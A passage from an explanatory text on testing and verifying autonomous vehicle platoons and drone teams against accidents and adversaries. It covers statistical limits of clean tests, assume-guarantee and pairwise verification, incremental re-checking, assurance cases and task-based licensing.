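The failures in these reports were accidents, so the reports probably do not include any that need many rare conditions at once. But an adversary might be able to create those conditions at will.

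An adversary can also choose the order and timing of events, as the hostile server leader did with its 10-millisecond delays. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, found that bugs that depend on indirect factors tend to take more factors to trigger. Tests can find such bugs only if the indirect factors are present during the test. An attacker could introduce a factor that the tests lacked, for instance by flooding a radio channel that was quiet in the laboratory.

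The method is still worthwhile, because it removes the simple faults that an adversary would find first. Engineers can also test the conditions an adversary controls more thoroughly. If it controls six of the ten yes-or-no conditions, those six have only 64 combinations, and a simulator can try all 64 for each combination of the other four.

### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose a platoon passes 300 random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The result therefore supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

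The limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If all 300 tests were on dry roads, they support no limit for rain. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must know how often each situation occurs in use, sample accordingly, reproduce the real surroundings and judge every result correctly.

The platoon can have a weakness that testing misses even when the limit on its failure rate is correct. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 combinations always causes a collision, and each test uses a combination chosen at random. There is about a 75 per cent chance that 300 tests will miss it. The platoon's failure rate is then about 0.1 per cent, well within the limit, but an adversary who can create that combination can make the platoon fail every time.

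Combining several such results also lowers confidence. If engineers run 300 clean tests in each of ten scenarios, they can be 95 per cent confident in each limit, but their confidence that all ten are right may be only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). To be 95 per cent confident in all ten, they would need about 528 clean tests in each. If they want only the overall failure rate, 300 clean tests drawn from the real mixture of scenarios are enough.

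Testing alone takes too long to show that a failure is very rare. The usual target for catastrophic failures of airliners is about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. Showing that an airliner meets the target would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years.

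Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. If analysis of the design makes engineers 95 per cent confident that the system contains no faults, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. They could then test for 10,000 hours, allow 100,000 hours of service in the first year, and use that experience to justify the next year. Early customers bear more risk under this plan, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage, provided that the future resembles the past. An adversary who discovers a weakness in the second year would make that assumption false.

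### What a failed attack shows

If hired attackers fail to make a platoon crash, the result shows only that they failed with the time, knowledge and equipment they had. Their attempts are not a random sample of possible attacks, so the 300-test calculation does not apply, even if they tried 300 times.

The length of a search can decide whether it finds a weakness. Suppose a weakness exists and anyone searching for it has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it on any day. A team that searches for ten working days has a 22 per cent chance of finding it, while a group of criminals that searches for 200 days has a 99 per cent chance.

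A failed attack can still be useful evidence, though. Engineers can measure the attacking team's skill by secretly planting known weaknesses. If the team finds 18 of 20, its failure to find others is useful evidence against similar weaknesses, but if it finds none, a clean report means very little. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, because the designers who planted them already knew where to look.

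### Goals that do not split

Engineers can also divide a proof by team member instead of by scenario, but a team may be able to do something that its members cannot guarantee separately. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) gives the example of two trains that share a tunnel. A signal shows red, 1 or 2, and each train can enter or leave the tunnel only while the signal shows its number. A controller can switch the signal to a train's number when that train is waiting, and back to red once the train has moved away. The goal is for both trains to keep using the tunnel forever.

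The two trains can take turns if, after leaving the tunnel, each rejoins the queue only while the signal shows the other's number. But train 1 cannot guarantee its own turns, because the controller may choose train 2 every time if train 2 always rejoins the queue at once. Each train can, however, make sure that the signal keeps returning to the other's number. Train 1 therefore depends on train 2 holding back, and a hostile train 2 could leave it waiting forever.

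Mikulski and colleagues prove that assume-guarantee reasoning is sound. If each team member can achieve its own goal under an assumption that its neighbours satisfy, the team can achieve all the goals together. The reverse does not hold, so the team may be able to succeed even if engineers cannot prove the separate goals.

Their remedy is to check small groups instead of single members. Some grouping always works, but in the worst case it is the whole team, which saves nothing. In simpler cases the saving is large. For six factory robots that deliver packages in pairs, checking the whole system ran out of memory, while checking by pairs took 0.36 seconds. With eight robots, even checking by pairs ran out of time. The researchers also had to decide themselves how to split the goal, which they describe as the main challenge, along with choosing the assumptions.

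### A drone team verified in pairs

A study from June 2026 used pairs to check drones that had learned for themselves how to communicate. In Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the drones move on a simulated grid of 20 by 20 squares, catch three stationary targets and send each other any of 128 signals. The method has four steps:

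1. Neural networks learn to control the drones by trial and error.
2. A program replaces each network with a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time.
3. A model checker calculates the probability that a given pair of drones will collide. It treats the other drones as moving at random, with habits estimated from 1,000 recorded runs.
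4. The researchers add up the probabilities for all the pairs.

Every collision involves at least one pair, so if the probabilities for the pairs are right, the true probability of a collision cannot be higher than their sum. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and the sum can become too cautious an estimate.

| Drones | Pairs | Sum of collision probabilities | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10% in a check of the whole team |
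| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38% in simulation |
| 10 | 45 | About 1.35%, if each pair has 0.03% | Exceeds the 1% limit although each pair is well below it |

The original networks, not the trees, would fly the drones, so Farooq and Iqbal also simulated those networks with five drones. The safety results they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the trees and the networks. The gap was larger for catching all three targets: the trees did so in 43.8 per cent of cases and the networks in 48.2 per cent.

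These gaps were measured, and the researchers have not proved a useful upper bound on them. Their theorem on the worst possible gap multiplies the 2.1 per cent disagreement by the 200 steps of a run, which gives 420 per cent and so rules nothing out. In practice, few of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that allowing for sampling error would raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, still below the limit.

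The method is less suited to properties that depend on the whole team. To test cooperation, the researchers checked groups of drones within radio range instead of isolated pairs, but the method is still limited for effects that pass along a chain of more than two messages. The researchers also exclude starting positions chosen by an adversary. A hostile drone would also be a problem, because the model assumes that the other drones behave as they did in the recorded runs.

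### Checking again after a change

An update can invalidate any of these results, but repeating every check may take too long. In MIRI's *Diana Spears on the safety of adaptive agents*, Spears, a computer scientist, describes a way to recheck only part of a plan. Her example is a lander and several rovers on Mars, each with a plan made of states, such as "receiving data", and conditions for moving between them. One safety property is that a rover never delivers data while the lander is transmitting.

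If a rover's plan changes from "move from location 3 to location 4" to "move from location 3 to location 6", incremental re-verification checks only that instruction and whatever depends on it. In Spears's experiments, this was up to half a billion times faster than checking the whole plan again, though the plan was tiny compared with real ones. She also proved that certain kinds of change always preserve certain kinds of property, so those properties need no new check after such changes. For other kinds, her results were negative, and the incremental check is still necessary.

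The shortcut works only if engineers know what changed and what depends on it. Retraining a neural network can change all of its internal numbers, leaving no small part to recheck. The Department of Defense warns that tests of a system that keeps learning show only how it performed at the time. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might later keep it off good ground. Such a system can also lose the ability to handle rare but important situations.

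Designers can make partial checks more reliable by keeping safety-critical software separate from the rest, as the Department of Defense recommends. An update to a truck's route planner would then need only limited testing if it cannot affect the brakes. But separation does not help when the change is outside the system. If an attacker buys a stronger jammer, a search for altered code will find nothing to recheck, because the truck's software has not changed.

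### Assurance cases

Engineers can record how this evidence fits together in an assurance case, a more general form of the safety case that regulators ask for. It consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Each main claim rests on smaller ones, down to claims that a test, measurement or proof supports directly. If the main claim is that the follower truck never hits the lead truck, part of the case might look like this.

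| Smaller claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of 25.5 metres is enough | Proof | The lead truck slows by at most 8 m/s², and the two claims below are true |
| The follower can slow by 6 m/s² | Track tests | Loads, brakes and road surfaces are like those in the tests |
| The follower's radar detects braking, and the brakes respond, within half a second | 300 random tests without a failure | Traffic and weather are like those in the tests, and nobody blinds the radar |

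The weakest part of the argument is the claim about the radar and brakes. The proof is exact but relies on this claim, and the evidence for it is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent. The evidence therefore does not justify the word "never" in the main claim.

Critics can object that a tidy document may persuade people without being right, especially if its authors want approval. An assumption that nobody noticed will not appear in the table. Bloomfield and Rushby say that stating the assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering. The Department of Defense says cases for complex systems become hard to manage, and judging overall confidence can be difficult and subjective.

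The usual reply is to have people challenge the case. They record possible "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and the people who wrote the case must answer each one. An outsider can challenge a written assumption about radar much more easily than one that exists only in a designer's head, although this process does not strengthen the evidence.

### Licensing by task

Instead of approving a system for everything at once, an authority can license it for particular tasks and conditions, much as a car licence does not cover buses. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, describe how this might work for a reconnaissance drone that has trouble avoiding obstacles in strong wind:

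1. The first licence covers light winds over flat ground.
2. Later licences cover either stronger winds or ground with obstacles, but not both at once.
3. The last licence covers general use.

The second stage accounts for how wind and obstacles interact. A drone that succeeds in each condition separately does not qualify for both together.

Licensing a system part by part is harder. Tate and colleagues found few concrete methods for combining licences for separate modules into a licence for the whole system. They also warn that a design change can undermine the earlier evidence, in which case engineers have to earn the licence again.

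A more basic problem is that a licence restricts the operator but not an adversary. If a drone's licence excludes areas with jamming, its owner can keep it away from known jammers, but somebody can still drive a jammer to where the drone is flying. The licence should also require the drone to end its flight safely if conditions move outside those permitted, for example by landing or flying home without GPS. Testers can check this by switching on a jammer during a licensed flight.
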